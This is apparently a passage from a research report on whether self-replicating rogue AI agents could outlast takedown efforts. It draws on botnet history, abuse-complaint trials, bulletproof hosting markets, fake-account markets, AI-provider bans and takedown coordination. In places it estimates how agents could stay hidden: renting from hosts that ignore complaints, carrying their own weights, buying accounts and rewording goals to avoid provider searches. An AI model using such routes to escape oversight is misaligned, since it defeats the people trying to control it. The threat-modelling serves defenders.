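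An agent would be less vulnerable to restarts than Mirai if it saved its files on the disk and set itself to start automatically, as two copies did in the worm experiments. It would have to store a model of perhaps 20 gigabytes, which is easier to spot than a bot program. But many people download the same published models for legitimate reasons, so finding the file would not prove that a machine was infected.

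The biggest difference between Conficker and an AI agent that carried its own model is that the agent could look for new weaknesses when the old ones ran out. Conficker kept spreading without its operators, but only by the methods already in its program, and it began to decline once few unprotected machines were left to infect. If 10,000 copies of an agent declined at Conficker's median rate, 1,000 would be left after five years. If those copies then found a way to raise their reproduction number to 1.4, the population would almost certainly recover.

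Defenders would also find it harder to tell whether their cleanup was working. Sinkholes work because bots contact their operators, and the telescope could recognise Mirai because every copy sent the same unusual probe. Agents that worked independently and used ordinary tools might not contact an operator or send recognisable probes. A model provider could count the accounts that agents used, but many copies might share one account, just as many Torpig bots shared one IP address.

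Ecologists often estimate the size of a wild animal population by comparing two samples, and the same method can be used for the infected addresses in the quarantine trial. Over about ten months, Shadowserver listed 658 infected addresses on the provider's network and the researchers' honeypots recorded 512, with 281 on both lists. Shadowserver therefore listed 55% of the addresses that the honeypots recorded. If it listed the same share of all infected addresses, the total was about 1,200.

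The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an address more likely to be on the other. Noisy devices probably turn up on both, so the true total was probably higher than the estimate. For AI agents the error could be much larger, because the copies best at hiding would be missing from both lists.

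## Hosting companies that act on complaints and those that do not

A rented server, unlike a home computer, has a hosting company that can switch it off in minutes. An AI agent that rents its servers can therefore survive only if its hosts don't know about it or don't shut it down.

### From complaint to shutdown

Most complaints begin when a person or a program detects hostile traffic from an internet address. Public registers show which company holds the address and usually give an email address for its abuse desk. Programs send many of the complaints. For example, Fail2Ban, which protects servers against password guessing, can email the attacker's host after a set number of failed logins.

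The abuse desk then works out which customer was using the address at the time. If that customer is a reseller, the complaint has to pass through another company before it reaches the person responsible. The desk also decides how urgent the complaint is. *Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2026) describes an industry guideline that ranks child sexual abuse material highest, then botnet command servers and traffic floods, with port scanning near the bottom. The host can ignore the complaint, forward it to the customer and wait, suspend the server, or end the contract. Most of this is voluntary, although since February 2024 the EU's Digital Services Act has required hosts to have a procedure for handling such complaints.

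Forwarding a complaint to the customer makes sense if the customer is the victim of a break-in and wants to fix the problem. If an AI agent had rented the server, the agent would receive the complaint and learn how it was detected. The host that Bijmans and colleagues studied gave customers six hours to deal with a reported command server before suspending them. An agent with another server ready could copy itself there in far less time, since a 20-gigabyte model takes under three minutes to send at one gigabit per second.

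### Trials in which researchers complained

In *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, Vasek and Moore (2012) sent notices about some websites that were spreading malware and none about similar sites. After one day, 32% of the sites with a detailed notice were clean, against 13% of the sites with no notice. After 16 days, the figures were 62% and 45%. Notices with few details worked about as well as no notice, and a second notice from another sender added nothing.

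These figures imply that a notice has most of its effect on the first day. Among sites still infected after that day, owners or hosts cleaned about 3.8% a day in the group with notices and 3.0% a day in the group without. Complaints seem to speed up the owners and hosts who are willing to act and make little difference to the rest.

Çetin, Hanif Jhaveri and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup*, tested whether the sender of an abuse complaint affects cleanup. They randomly assigned 486 websites hacked by the Asprox botnet to one of three complaint senders or to no complaint. They sent each complaint to both the host and the site's owner.

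| Sender | Sites, December 2014 | Clean after 16 days | Sites, January 2015 | Clean after 16 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No complaint | 17 | 35% | 229 | 26% |
| Unknown individual with a Gmail address | 23 | 70% | 57 | 49% |
| University | 17 | 65% | 61 | 44% |
| StopBadware, a non-profit that fights malware | 20 | 81% | 62 | 48% |

Complaints clearly helped in both rounds, but the differences between senders were small enough to be due to chance. Cleaning was less common in January, probably because Asprox had become harder to detect. By then, its malicious pages opened mostly through the full links in its scam emails and otherwise showed an error message, so an abuse desk that checked without those links would find nothing wrong.

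If sites became clean at a constant rate, the best result in the table (81%) would mean an average cleanup time of just under 10 days, barely short enough to shrink a population whose members copy themselves every 10 days. StopBadware's January result would mean about 24 days. Both averages start from the complaint, so they leave out the time before somebody noticed the infection. They also describe sites whose owners mostly did not want them to stay infected.

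Hosts rarely detect compromised websites on their own. In a test reported in 2013, Canali, Balzarotti and Francillon put their own vulnerable websites on 22 shared hosting services and attacked them repeatedly in five ways. They complained to a host only after 25 days without a reaction. The great majority of the hosts had missed even simple signs of the attacks.

### A host that ignored most complaints

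The trials dealt with whichever hosts held the hacked sites. Bijmans and colleagues studied one Dutch host with a bad reputation, using records that investigators copied in a 2020 raid. The host received 1.3 million complaints in nine years and passed on 2.6% of them to customers, or about 10% excluding copyright complaints.

| Subject of complaint | Complaints | Passed on to the customer | Median time until the host did so |
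|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright and trademarks | 1,000,730 | 0.4% | 124 hours |
| Malware, phishing, password guessing | 146,572 | 8.6% | 68 hours |
| Port scanning, comment spam | 68,546 | 3.9% | 47 hours |
| Spam | 40,118 | 19% | 34 hours |
| Command servers, traffic floods | 9,480 | 11% | 28 hours |
| Child sexual abuse and other harmful material | 9,247 | 46% | 0 hours |

The last figure is zero because the host, under government pressure, set up a website that handled these reports almost immediately.

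The host paid most attention to complainants who could hurt its business. Spamhaus publishes lists of IP addresses that many mail servers block, and it can list a host's whole network if the host ignores its complaints. It did this in 2011, and the host told the customer responsible that thousands of people could no longer send email. The host passed on 84% of Spamhaus's reports about command servers, whereas Fail2Ban's automatic emails rarely had any effect. In nine years it ended only four customers' contracts for abuse, all over traffic floods, which also disrupted its own network.

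In Çetin and colleagues' 2016 trial, who sent the complaint made no clear difference, which seems to contradict this. That is probably because StopBadware, a respected sender, had no way to punish hosts that ignored it. A host may care little about a sender's reputation but a great deal about whether the sender can cut off its customers.

An AI agent looking for machines to break into would mostly cause complaints about port scanning and password guessing, which this host usually ignored. One customer drew 29,623 complaints in two years, and the host left most of them unanswered. These rates come from a single company, and the researchers had to match many notices to complaints by address and date. When in doubt, they assumed the host had told the customer, so the true rates may be lower.

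### MaxiDed and the resale of ordinary servers

A bulletproof host with its own network is fairly easy to identify, because so much abuse comes from its addresses. MaxiDed was harder to identify because it owned no network. Dutch and Thai police closed it in May 2018, arrested two men and seized more than seven years of records. Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues (2019) analysed those records in *Platforms in Everything*.

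MaxiDed ran a marketplace where independent merchants listed servers they could rent from ordinary hosting companies, selected the kinds of abuse they would allow, and added a markup. MaxiDed took 20% of each sale. Customers saw only MaxiDed's name, and the ordinary host usually saw only the merchant. The servers came from 394 hosting companies, 15 of which supplied half of the servers sold for abuse. Of the servers checked in public address registers, only 24% had any record that the host had sublet the address, and none of the records named MaxiDed. A complaint would therefore reach a legitimate company that might never have heard of MaxiDed.

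Permission to commit abuse was cheap. The median price of a physical server was $146 a month with permission and $95 without it. A virtual server, which is a share of a physical one, cost $35 with permission and $25 without. The riskiest category, which let customers fake the source address of their traffic, cost about 3.5 times as much as a server with no permission. Merchants offered 14,931 packages that allowed abuse, but customers bought only a fifth of them, so demand limited the business.

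MaxiDed's customers paid in advance and got no refund if the ordinary host closed the server early. To limit their losses, they treated servers as disposable and rented for shorter periods when they planned something riskier. MaxiDed charged extra for help after a shutdown. Noroozian and colleagues think "agile abuse enabler" describes the business better than "bulletproof", because it sold quick replacements more than protection.

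MaxiDed's hosting business took in $3.4 million over seven years, kept about $280,000 of it before wages and office costs, and lost money in its last two years. Its owners made far more from a file-sharing site that they ran on servers rented through MaxiDed's marketplace. The site was also a major source of child sexual abuse material. Noroozian and colleagues conclude that even a small rise in costs might have made the hosting unsustainable. Raising costs might not work, however, if the owners wanted cheap servers mainly for a profitable business of their own.

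### What cut-off hosts did next

A hosting company with its own network depends on other networks to carry its traffic. McColo, in San Jose, California, housed command servers for several of the largest spam botnets. On 11 November 2008, the two networks that connected it to the internet cut it off after Brian Krebs, a Washington Post reporter, sent them evidence. Worldwide spam fell almost at once by more than half, and by some counts as much as three-quarters.

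McColo got back online for a few hours that weekend through another network, and the Rustock botnet's operators used the time to point their bots to new servers. Srizbi's operators recovered their bots about two weeks after the cut-off, because the bots automatically tried newly generated domain names. The drop in spam was so large because many criminals had put their servers in one place. It reduced their business for about four months, and by Google's count spam was back to its old level by March 2009.

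Hosts have since learned to change their identity. Each independent network has a number that other networks use to route traffic to it. A host that loses its number can register a new company, get a new number and move its old IP addresses to it. American, British and other agencies warned in 2025 that this takes two to five business days, according to Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals* (2026). The security company Silent Push counted 50 bulletproof hosts that had lost their numbers in the previous 12 months.

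Governments have also used sanctions, which forbid people and companies under their jurisdiction to do business with a host.

| Host | Sanctions in 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Zservers | US, UK and Australia, February | Dutch police took 127 of its servers offline that week |
| Stark Industries | EU, May | It moved to a Dutch company under a new name; Dutch investigators seized over 800 servers and arrested two men in May 2026 |
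| Aeza | US, July | It began moving its addresses to a British company within weeks; the US sanctioned that company in November |
| Media Land | US, UK and Australia, November | US prosecutors published charges against three men and two companies in July 2026 |

Stark's owners had about 12 days' warning of the sanctions because the press reported on leaked documents that named them, according to Tech Times' *Dutch FIOD Seizes 800 Servers of Bulletproof Hoster Powering Russian Cyberattacks* (2026). Stark's scanning and attack traffic then continued from the new company with little interruption. The sanctions did give investigators a crime to charge, since the two men arrested are accused of helping a sanctioned business.

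Media Land's operators are in Russia. The Record reports that prosecutors filed the charges in December 2024, almost a year before the sanctions, and that they cover 44 victims who lost $62 million. By the time prosecutors made the charges public, the US was offering up to $10 million for information about people linked to the operators and to foreign governments, according to emailexpert. Police need to be able to reach the hardware or the people, and offering a reward is a weak substitute for that.

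Law enforcement can't always shut down a hosting company, even when its hardware is within reach. The Dutch host that Bijmans and colleagues studied had moved its registration to the Seychelles and changed its brand several times, but kept its data centre in the Netherlands. It was still in business five years after a raid.

The newest case is Virtualine, also called Omegatech, which had hosted much of StealC's rebuilt network. It had sold customers a recovery plan since March 2026. Under the plan, it promised to move a customer's servers to an unconnected shell company and switch them back on if police made an official request about that customer, according to the US Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026). Virtualine kept one customer after police in three countries had warned it about child sexual abuse material on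 that customer's server.

On 27 October 2026 the US announced the seizure of Virtualine's main domain name. Dutch police took dozens of physical servers, which shut down hundreds of virtual ones, and obtained data on more than 3,000 customers, according to Cybernews' *International crackdown takes bulletproof hosting provider offline*. TechRadar's *FBI leads action to shut down Virtualine bulletproof service* reported no arrests. Within hours, Virtualine posted a letter on a second domain saying it could rebrand and carry on in perhaps a day.

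*FBI Seizes Domain of Bulletproof Hosting Provider Virtualine* (Computer Crime Research Center, 2026) reports that TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency payments, called the operation a disruption, not a shutdown, because customers might still reach some of the servers. Silent Push also found parts of Virtualine's network still reachable, but few other networks were carrying its traffic. Wes (2026), a writer for the security company AlphaHunt, argues in *The Criminal Host Sold a Recovery Plan* that the test is whether a known customer gets its service back. Nobody had shown this happening by 3 November, but that is only a week of evidence.

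### Could AI agents live there?

An API-dependent agent could easily rent a server from a bulletproof host. Bengio and colleagues found that agents could not reliably pass identity checks, but bulletproof hosts don't ask for identification. CrazyRDP, from which Dutch police seized about 250 servers in November 2025, required only a username and password, according to TechRadar's *Bulletproof hosting service shut down in massive police sting*. A virtual server would cost $35 a month at MaxiDed's prices, much less than the $168 a week that an agent might spend on running costs.

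The host can't protect the agent's access to its model, however. The model provider could refuse calls from networks known to tolerate crime. That would work against a host like McColo but not against MaxiDed, which resold servers whose addresses belonged to hundreds of ordinary companies. Censys' *Hiding in Plain Sight* describes this kind of resale as the method many bulletproof hosts now use.

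An agent that carries its own weights needs more hardware, and no one seems to have studied whether bulletproof hosts rent out GPUs. Noroozian and colleagues sorted MaxiDed's offers by price and permitted abuse, not by processor. A marketplace like MaxiDed could in principle list GPU servers from any ordinary host that has them, but they would be expensive. If each of the 16 GPUs needed for Kimi K3 cost $2 an hour, one installation would cost about $23,000 a month before any markup. MaxiDed's income from all its customers averaged about $38,000 a month.

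A small model wouldn't need a GPU. Inkling 2 Mini could run on a rented server with an ordinary processor and enough memory, at perhaps 12 tokens a second, going by the earlier estimate for a desktop computer. The server might cost about as much as MaxiDed's, $146 a month. If the model could also complete the copying sequence, the agent could store its own weights and run on the kind of server that bulletproof hosts already sell.

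MaxiDed's records also give a rough idea of how long a copy might last. In the riskiest category, ordinary hosts closed 19% of the servers before the lease ended, and the median lease was 31 days. If closures happened at a constant rate and every lease had the median length, a server would run for about five months on average before a host closed it. An agent that made a copy every 10 days would produce about 15 copies in that time, if it could pay for them. Five months is probably too high, because customers who lost a server typically lost only six days of the lease, which suggests that many of the closed leases were short. But even if servers lasted only a fifth as long, the reproduction number would be near three, so these hosts could be the kind of refuge that Qu and colleagues' argument depends on.

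MaxiDed would also have had room for more customers. It had 2,921 abuse-permitting offers open when police closed it, and its customers had never rented more than 1,620 servers at once.

Running on a criminal host would also be risky for an agent. The operator can read whatever customers store on its machines, so it could take the agent's cryptocurrency or stolen API keys, and the agent would have little recourse. A police raid would remove every copy in the building on the same day and give police the disks, including any notes about where other copies are running.

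## Account bans and the return of banned users

An agent on a rented server also needs email addresses, somewhere to keep money and, if it calls someone else's model, an account with the company that runs the model. Any company that provides one of these services can close the agent's account. Account bans happen on a larger scale than any other kind of removal. Facebook removed about 12 million fake accounts a day in the last quarter of 2025, while Kimwolf, a large botnet, had two million devices.

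### Facebook's removals and what remains

Those daily removals totaled 1.1 billion accounts in the quarter. According to Meta's *Our Policies Against Scams and Fraud*, the company found 99.9% of these accounts before any user reported them. Even so, Meta (2026) estimates that about 5% of Facebook's daily users in that quarter were fake.

| Quarter of 2025 | Fake accounts removed | Estimated share of users that were fake |
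|---|---|---|
| First | 1 billion | 3% of monthly users |
| Second | 687 million | 4% of monthly users |
| Third | 692 million | 4% of daily users |
| Fourth | 1.1 billion | 5% of daily users |

Meta used monthly users for the first half of the year and daily users for the second, so the rise from 3% to 5% may partly reflect the change in measure. Removals vary even more over longer periods. PPC Land's *Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, VAB analysis finds* gives yearly totals of 6.5 billion in both 2019 and 2021 but 2.6 billion in 2023.

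The number of fake accounts in existence depends on how many new ones appear each day and how long each one lasts. Facebook had about 2.1 billion daily users at the end of 2023, when Meta last published the number. If 5% as many accounts were fake, there would be about 105 million fake accounts. If that total is steady and Meta removes 12 million fake accounts a day, the average fake account lasts about nine days.

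That average could combine two very different groups. If 99% of the accounts last ten minutes, the other 1%, about 120,000 a day, would have to last nearly two and a half years on average to keep 105 million in existence. A split like this is probably closer to the truth than nine days for every account. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* says that the company blocks millions of attempts to create fake accounts every day and detects millions more accounts, often within minutes of their creation. Some of the survivors may be harmless, because Meta counts a personal profile for a pet or a business as fake.

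The 99.9% figure is a share of the accounts that Meta removed. It leaves out fake accounts that nobody finds, so it could be the same whether 1% or 20% of users were fake. The removal total is also a poor measure of success. It excludes attempts that Meta blocks at sign-up, so better blocking would make it fall, and one spammer whose program keeps trying to create accounts could make it rise.

If an AI company or government reported shutting down a million copies of a rogue agent, the count would be similarly ambiguous. It might mean that defenders were winning or that the agent was copying itself very quickly. To tell which, defenders would need to estimate how many copies were still running. Meta can make such an estimate for Facebook only because it has a list of every account.

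### How long abusive accounts last

The most detailed public measurements of account lifetimes are old. *Suspended Accounts in Retrospect* (Thomas, Grier and colleagues, 2011) studied 1.1 million accounts that Twitter suspended over seven months in 2010 and 2011. The median account was active for one day and sent 13 tweets.

*The Role of the Underground Economy in Social Network Spam and Abuse* (Thomas, 2013) reports that, of the accounts studied, Twitter suspended 77% within a day of their first tweet and 92% within three days, though one lasted 178 days. If Twitter had kept catching accounts at the first day's rate, only about 1% would have been left after three days, not 8%, so some accounts were evidently harder to catch than others.

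About a third of the accounts tweeted as fast as they could and lasted a median of three days. Another tenth tweeted slowly and lasted a median of seven days. Both groups sent almost the same number of tweets before suspension, 98 and 97. This is consistent with each tweet carrying a similar risk of exposure, so it supports the earlier argument that an agent gains little by being patient. The remaining accounts lasted a median of one day and sent about five tweets. Thomas suspects that many of them shared an email address or IP address with accounts that Twitter had already suspended.

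These lifetimes describe only the accounts that Twitter caught. Thomas also checked 200 accounts that were still active and found 12 spammers. At that rate, there would be 1.9 million uncaught spam accounts against about one million caught, so Twitter would have caught only 37%. Given the margin of error for such a small sample, the share could be anywhere from a quarter to just over half.

The spammers that Twitter missed behaved much like the ones it suspended. Thomas thinks they fell just short of the threshold Twitter set to avoid suspending legitimate users. Any company that closes accounts has to weigh missing abusers against removing legitimate users. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), about 91% of Facebook's enforcement actions in the first half of 2026 were correct. That figure covers enforcement generally, not just fake accounts, but a company that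 already gets roughly one action in eleven wrong would be reluctant to act on weaker evidence.

A spam campaign could last far longer than its accounts. One campaign, whose operators earned commissions by advertising other companies' products through a service called Clickbank, was active throughout the seven months of the study. It used about 16,000 accounts, an average of 76 new ones a day. The median account lasted one day, so the campaign lasted about 200 times as long as a typical account. The spammers could keep replacing accounts because accounts were cheap, and many spammers didn't have to create their own.

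### The market in ready-made accounts

Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013), in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, bought about 121,000 Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, with Twitter's permission. The median price was four cents per account. Sellers delivered 70% of orders within a day and 90% within three days. They got past Twitter's limits on sign-ups by using thousands of hacked computers around the world, so 79% of the accounts came from different IP addresses. They also used services that solve CAPTCHAs.

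Sellers also created accounts months before they sold them. Websites often need stronger evidence to suspend an old account than a new one, so buyers wanted "pre-aged" accounts. The practice continues at a much larger scale. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes more than 575,000 Facebook accounts, created mostly in Pakistan, that Meta believes somebody was storing for later use. Most had done almost nothing, so Meta's usual detection methods had little behaviour to examine.

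Thomas, McCoy and colleagues used the accounts they had bought to work out how each seller's sign-ups differed from ordinary ones. They found several million more accounts that fitted the patterns, and Twitter disabled 95% of them at once. The researchers then placed 16 new orders with the ten sellers that had the largest stocks, and 90% of the 14,067 accounts they received were already suspended.

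The effect faded quickly. According to Boing Boing (2013), the sellers soon adapted and went back to registering accounts. Of another 6,879 accounts the researchers bought two weeks after the suspensions, 54% did not work on delivery, down from about 90% just after the suspensions. Sellers did not noticeably raise their prices, but the 90% failure rate meant that buyers paid about 40 cents for each working account. Two weeks later, they paid about nine cents.

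Suppose an agent relies on bought accounts that last one day each. When it loses an account, it buys new ones until one works, but gives up after a set number of failures. The table shows how long the agent would last on average if each purchase succeeds or fails independently.

| Share of bought accounts already suspended | Gives up after 1 failure | After 5 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (just after the suspensions) | 1.1 days | 1.7 days | 8 days |
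| 54% (two weeks later) | 1.9 days | 22 days | Practically unlimited |

Just after the suspensions, an agent that copied itself every ten days would not last long enough to replace itself, even if it tried 20 accounts each time. Two weeks later, five accounts would be enough and would cost 20 cents. Accounts from one seller tend to fail together, so an agent that always used the same seller would do worse than the table suggests.

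Buying accounts also has risks. Eight of the sellers tried to supply duplicates, and one tried to sell the researchers the same 1,000 accounts three times. Somebody logged back into about 10% of the accounts after the sale, and other people later used 6%. A seller who kept the password to an agent's account could take it over, and might get it banned by reselling it to a spammer.

### Recognising someone who comes back

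Nobody can measure directly how often banned users return, because one who returns unrecognised looks like a new user. Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022), in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, instead studied 8,551 pairs of accounts from cases that Wikipedia had identified. Each pair consisted of a banned account and a later one belonging to the same person. The new accounts resembled the old ones in their usernames, the pages they edited, and the way they wrote.

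The researchers then tested how well simple statistical models could use these similarities. Given one banned user who later returned and one who did not, a model picked out the returner 78% of the time. Models did better at spotting a returner's new account soon after it started editing, scoring 85% on the same measure. They did best at finding a known returner's earlier banned account, which they almost always ranked first.

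Those results probably overstate how well the models work. Wikipedia could identify these people because they had kept some of their habits, so anyone who came back with a new style and new interests is missing from the data. Returning users on Wikipedia also usually want to resume the same argument on the same page, whereas someone who only wants a working account has much less reason to behave recognisably.

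Meta's recent cases involve more careful opponents. In the report that describes the stored accounts, Meta says that disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them". Its example is Doppelganger, a Russian influence campaign whose operators responded to years of removals by splitting one large operation into several smaller ones with different tactics. Meta also removed about 9,000 accounts and other assets of a terrorist organisation that was trying to re-establish itself. Meta used language models to automate part of this work.

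Some of the clues Meta relied on would not work against a capable AI agent. Meta found the 575,000 stored accounts partly because a program had generated their Hindi names in combinations that a native speaker would rarely use. A language model could easily choose ordinary names. But Meta found another network, with more than 500,000 accounts and pages, because a small number of devices controlled a very large share of the accounts. An agent could avoid that pattern only by renting or hacking many devices or addresses.

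### Bans by AI companies

AI companies can learn much more about their customers than Facebook can, because customers send them instructions. A model keeps nothing between calls, so an agent has to resend its goals, notes and recent actions with each call. A provider that found one bad agent could search its other traffic for the same goals and notes, though copies of that agent could avoid the search by rewording them. Few botnet operators have had to disguise their plans this way, since bots don't send those plans to a company that wants to stop them.

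Criminals already try to keep any one account from revealing much. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who signed up with temporary email addresses and used each account for a single conversation, in which he made one small improvement to his program. OpenAI still connected the accounts and banned them. Banned groups also try again. OpenAI banned accounts belonging to Stop News, a Russian influence operation, in 2024, and in October 2025 it reported banning more.

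Anthropic described the largest known case in February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using its Claude models' answers to train their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One reseller's network ran over 20,000 accounts at the same time, mixed the distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them.

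A network like this shows that somebody can keep thousands of fraudulent accounts open with a leading AI company, at least for a while. It is weaker evidence that an AI agent could do the same, because the operators were probably people running a business, with money and staff. But an agent might not need to if it could buy access from the reseller.

Providers' views of their own traffic also have large gaps:

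- A provider sees only its own part of an operation that uses several companies' models.
- If requests come through a reseller or a stolen key, they appear to come from the reseller's accounts or the key's owner.
- Some business customers have agreements under which the provider doesn't store their requests, so it can't search them later.
- The provider often can't check a customer's explanation. The hackers in a 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted told Claude that they were testing companies' defences for a security firm. Meta has seen people present requests for malware as research for education.

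Anthropic took about ten days to work out the extent of the 2025 campaign, and banned accounts as it found them. An agent needed far less time to copy itself in Palisade's tests, but the earlier estimate of copying rates assumed that finding a new machine would take at least that long.

Meta has published a breakdown of about a month of requests to its chatbot, Meta AI, that its software flagged as possible hacking. Almost 92% involved developing attack code, while only 1% involved avoiding detection. Meta concludes that most of these users were still at an early stage and had not begun real attacks. That is plausible, but skilled attackers may prefer other models or word their requests so that the software doesn't flag them. Meta says its findings depend on where and how it looks.

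Meta has not yet seen threat actors make extensive use of AI agents. If agents became common among its users, their traffic would look different from these requests. A hacking filter would not flag an agent for checking its email or renting a server, and a customer's legitimate agent would send very similar calls. Providers might have to look for agents that no person seems to be supervising, but that is hard to tell from text alone.

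### What bans cost an agent

Bans shorten the life of an account, and each replacement costs money. Both effects influence whether a population of agents can persist, because an agent with no account left stops running, and money spent on accounts can't be spent on copies.

The fraudulent accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, according to Anthropic's figures. An agent that called its model once a minute would reach that number in 11 hours, so it would need about 15 accounts a week. The agent in the earlier example earned $200 a week and had $32 of that left to put towards a copy.

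| Price of an account | Weekly cost of accounts | Left over for copying | Time to save for a copy's first week |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.04 | $0.60 | $31.40 | 5 weeks |
| $1.50 | $23 | $9 | 18 weeks |
| $2.12 | $32 | Nothing | Never |

The median price of a Twitter account in 2013 was $0.04. Thomas and colleagues found that a Facebook account then cost $0.10 without phone verification and between $0.45 and $1.50 with it. If accounts with AI companies cost $1.50, the highest of these prices, the agent's reproduction number would fall from about 0.4 to 0.1, assuming that each copy still lasted 14 days. This agent's population would shrink even if accounts were free, but the cost would barely affect an agent that earned $600 a week. The prices are old and come from other kinds of service. The figure of 670 exchanges is an average over accounts that Anthropic may have banned at very different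 stages.

Requiring a phone number seems to have raised the price of accounts at least fourfold, far more than disabling several million accounts did. Providers that want to make accounts expensive for agents might therefore do better to check identities at sign-up than to ban more accounts afterwards. However, identity checks also put off legitimate customers, and they don't stop an agent from stealing the account of someone who has already passed them.

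A ban's effect also depends on where else an agent can go. If only three companies offered a model good enough to run the agent, and all three recognised it, the whole population could stop within hours. But Moonshot AI has published the weights of Kimi K3, so any company with enough GPUs can sell access to it. With dozens of such companies, an agent needs only one that checks its customers badly, much as the spammers needed only a few sellers that could still get accounts past Twitter's checks.

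Agents that carry their own weights have no account with a model provider that could be banned. They may still need accounts for other things, such as renting servers, receiving payments or sending email, so bans could make them poorer and slow their copying. An agent that runs on hacked machines and steals what it needs can do without most of these accounts too.

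## How companies, registrars, courts and police coordinate

A company can ban its own customers without asking anyone. Removing a botnet spread across many companies and countries takes cooperation, because the people who know most about it usually can't act on that knowledge. Security firms analyze malware and learn where the bots get their commands, but they have no right to access the infected machines. An internet provider knows which household uses an IP address but may not know that a device there is infected. Police can make arrests and courts can issue orders only within their own countries.

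Registrars sell domain names, but a registry runs each ending, such as .com or .de, and can block or redirect any name under it. Verisign, the American company that runs .com, lists its options as notifying the registrar, asking for a transfer, placing a hold on the name or changing where it points. It also has to agree on timing with police, other registries and ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the world's domain names.

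Registries can also drop registrars that tolerate abuse. Poland's registry ended its agreement with the registrar Domain Silver in July 2013. According to CERT Polska's *Takeover of Domain Silver, Inc .pl domains* (2013), defenders had by then sinkholed 20 botnets whose operators used Domain Silver. But registrars vary a lot, and operators can move between them. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 the number of domains linked to botnet command servers rose about tenfold at PDR, an Indian registrar, and fell by 90% at the registrar REGRU.

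### The Conficker Working Group

The Conficker worm led these organisations to work together on a scale they had not tried before. Each infected computer used a formula to generate 250 domain names a day and checked them for instructions. The worm's author could generate the same list and needed to register only one name to send instructions, so defenders had to register or block all 250 every day.

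At first, the security company Support Intelligence bought about 500 domain names a day with its own money. On 28 January 2009 it asked ICANN for help with the cost, according to *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010). Six days later, ICANN, the FBI, Microsoft, several researchers and the registries that ran .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz met in Atlanta. The registries agreed to block the names, and ICANN agreed to waive its fees, the first such request it had received. By 12 February, when the group announced itself, it had registered every name Conficker would generate in the next ten days.

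The group also needed help from China's registry, because the worm used domain names ending in .cn. Members expected trouble, but China agreed to help soon after a public holiday. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security based on interviews with 15 members, also reports that some analysts thought China had taken over names that already had owners, without checking them first.

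Conficker's author soon responded with a new version, known as Conficker C, which from 1 April would generate 50,000 domain names a day under 116 endings, most of them belonging to individual countries. ICANN had about three weeks to find more than 100 registries and persuade them to block the names. Some of the contact details it held were wrong or led to people with no authority to act. One registry thought that ICANN was threatening it. Some wouldn't block names without a court order, and Piscitello points out that even a day's wait is a problem when the list changes daily. A few said that blocking would break national rules. Most cooperated, and according to The Rendon Group the defenders blocked every name due on 1 April.

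A single registry's refusal to cooperate could have undone this work. Each copy of Conficker C tried 500 of the 50,000 names generated each day. If those names were spread evenly across the domain endings, one uncooperative registry would have had about 430 of them. By registering them all, the worm's author would have reached about 99% of the infected computers on the first day. Registering a single name would have reached only 1% a day.

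The older versions left less room for error, because every infected computer tried all 250 names. In March the group missed two or three names (The Rendon Group gives both figures), and the author moved nearly a million computers to the new version.

All but one of the members interviewed thought the group had at least partly succeeded in keeping the author from using the botnet for a major attack. But computers with the new version could also pass files to one another, and on 8 April the author used this to install a spam program and fake security software on them. Because the author could still reach many computers but did little with them, the absence of a major attack is weak evidence that blocking the domain names prevented one.

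Members were much harsher about efforts to clean infected computers, which some called an "absolute failure". At least five million were still infected when The Rendon Group did its interviews. Organisation was another problem. By late March the mailing list had at least 300 people on it, and some members feared that the worm's author was reading it. Many members were volunteers with other jobs, so nobody could order anyone to double-check a list. One member described the US government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". Some national registries later stopped blocking names for Conficker C, partly because of the cost and doubts about their legal position. Piscitello warned that nobody had yet faced two such emergencies at once.

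### What replaced the volunteers

The Shadowserver Foundation, which set up the Conficker mailing list, now does some of this work permanently. It collects data on infected addresses and sends it to the networks responsible. It calls itself the world's largest notifier of victims. It also worked with national computer emergency teams in the Sality operation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. But Shadowserver can only warn, and emailed warnings made no measurable difference in the Mirai clean-up trial.

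Defenders also need somewhere to keep the domain names they seize. *Introducing… The Registrar of Last Resort* (2016), by Shadowserver's Benedict Addis, describes a registrar that exists only to quarantine malicious names. Its example is the CryptoLocker ransomware, which could generate 1,000 names a day under seven domain endings. Cybercrime Information Center's *Malware Activity in Domain Registrars* (2024) ranks the Registrar of Last Resort first by number of malware domains, with 8,672 in the second quarter of 2024, almost four times as many as the next company. It probably ranks first because it holds names that defenders have seized, so judging registrars by this count alone would rate one of the most helpful as the worst.

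ICANN has also created a faster procedure that lets a registry ask to be excused from parts of its contract so it can act against a security threat. The procedure covers registries for general endings such as .com but not national registries, which were the hardest to coordinate against Conficker.

### Microsoft's lawsuits and the No-IP seizure

Companies can also get court orders without the police. Microsoft sues botnet operators, often without knowing their names, and asks the judge for a temporary order before they learn of the case. In its 2020 suit against the Trickbot botnet, it relied on hacking law, intellectual property law and claims for ordinary civil wrongs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024). A judge who accepts such claims can order American registries to hand over domain names. Microsoft used this method against several of the botnets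 already described, including Nitol.

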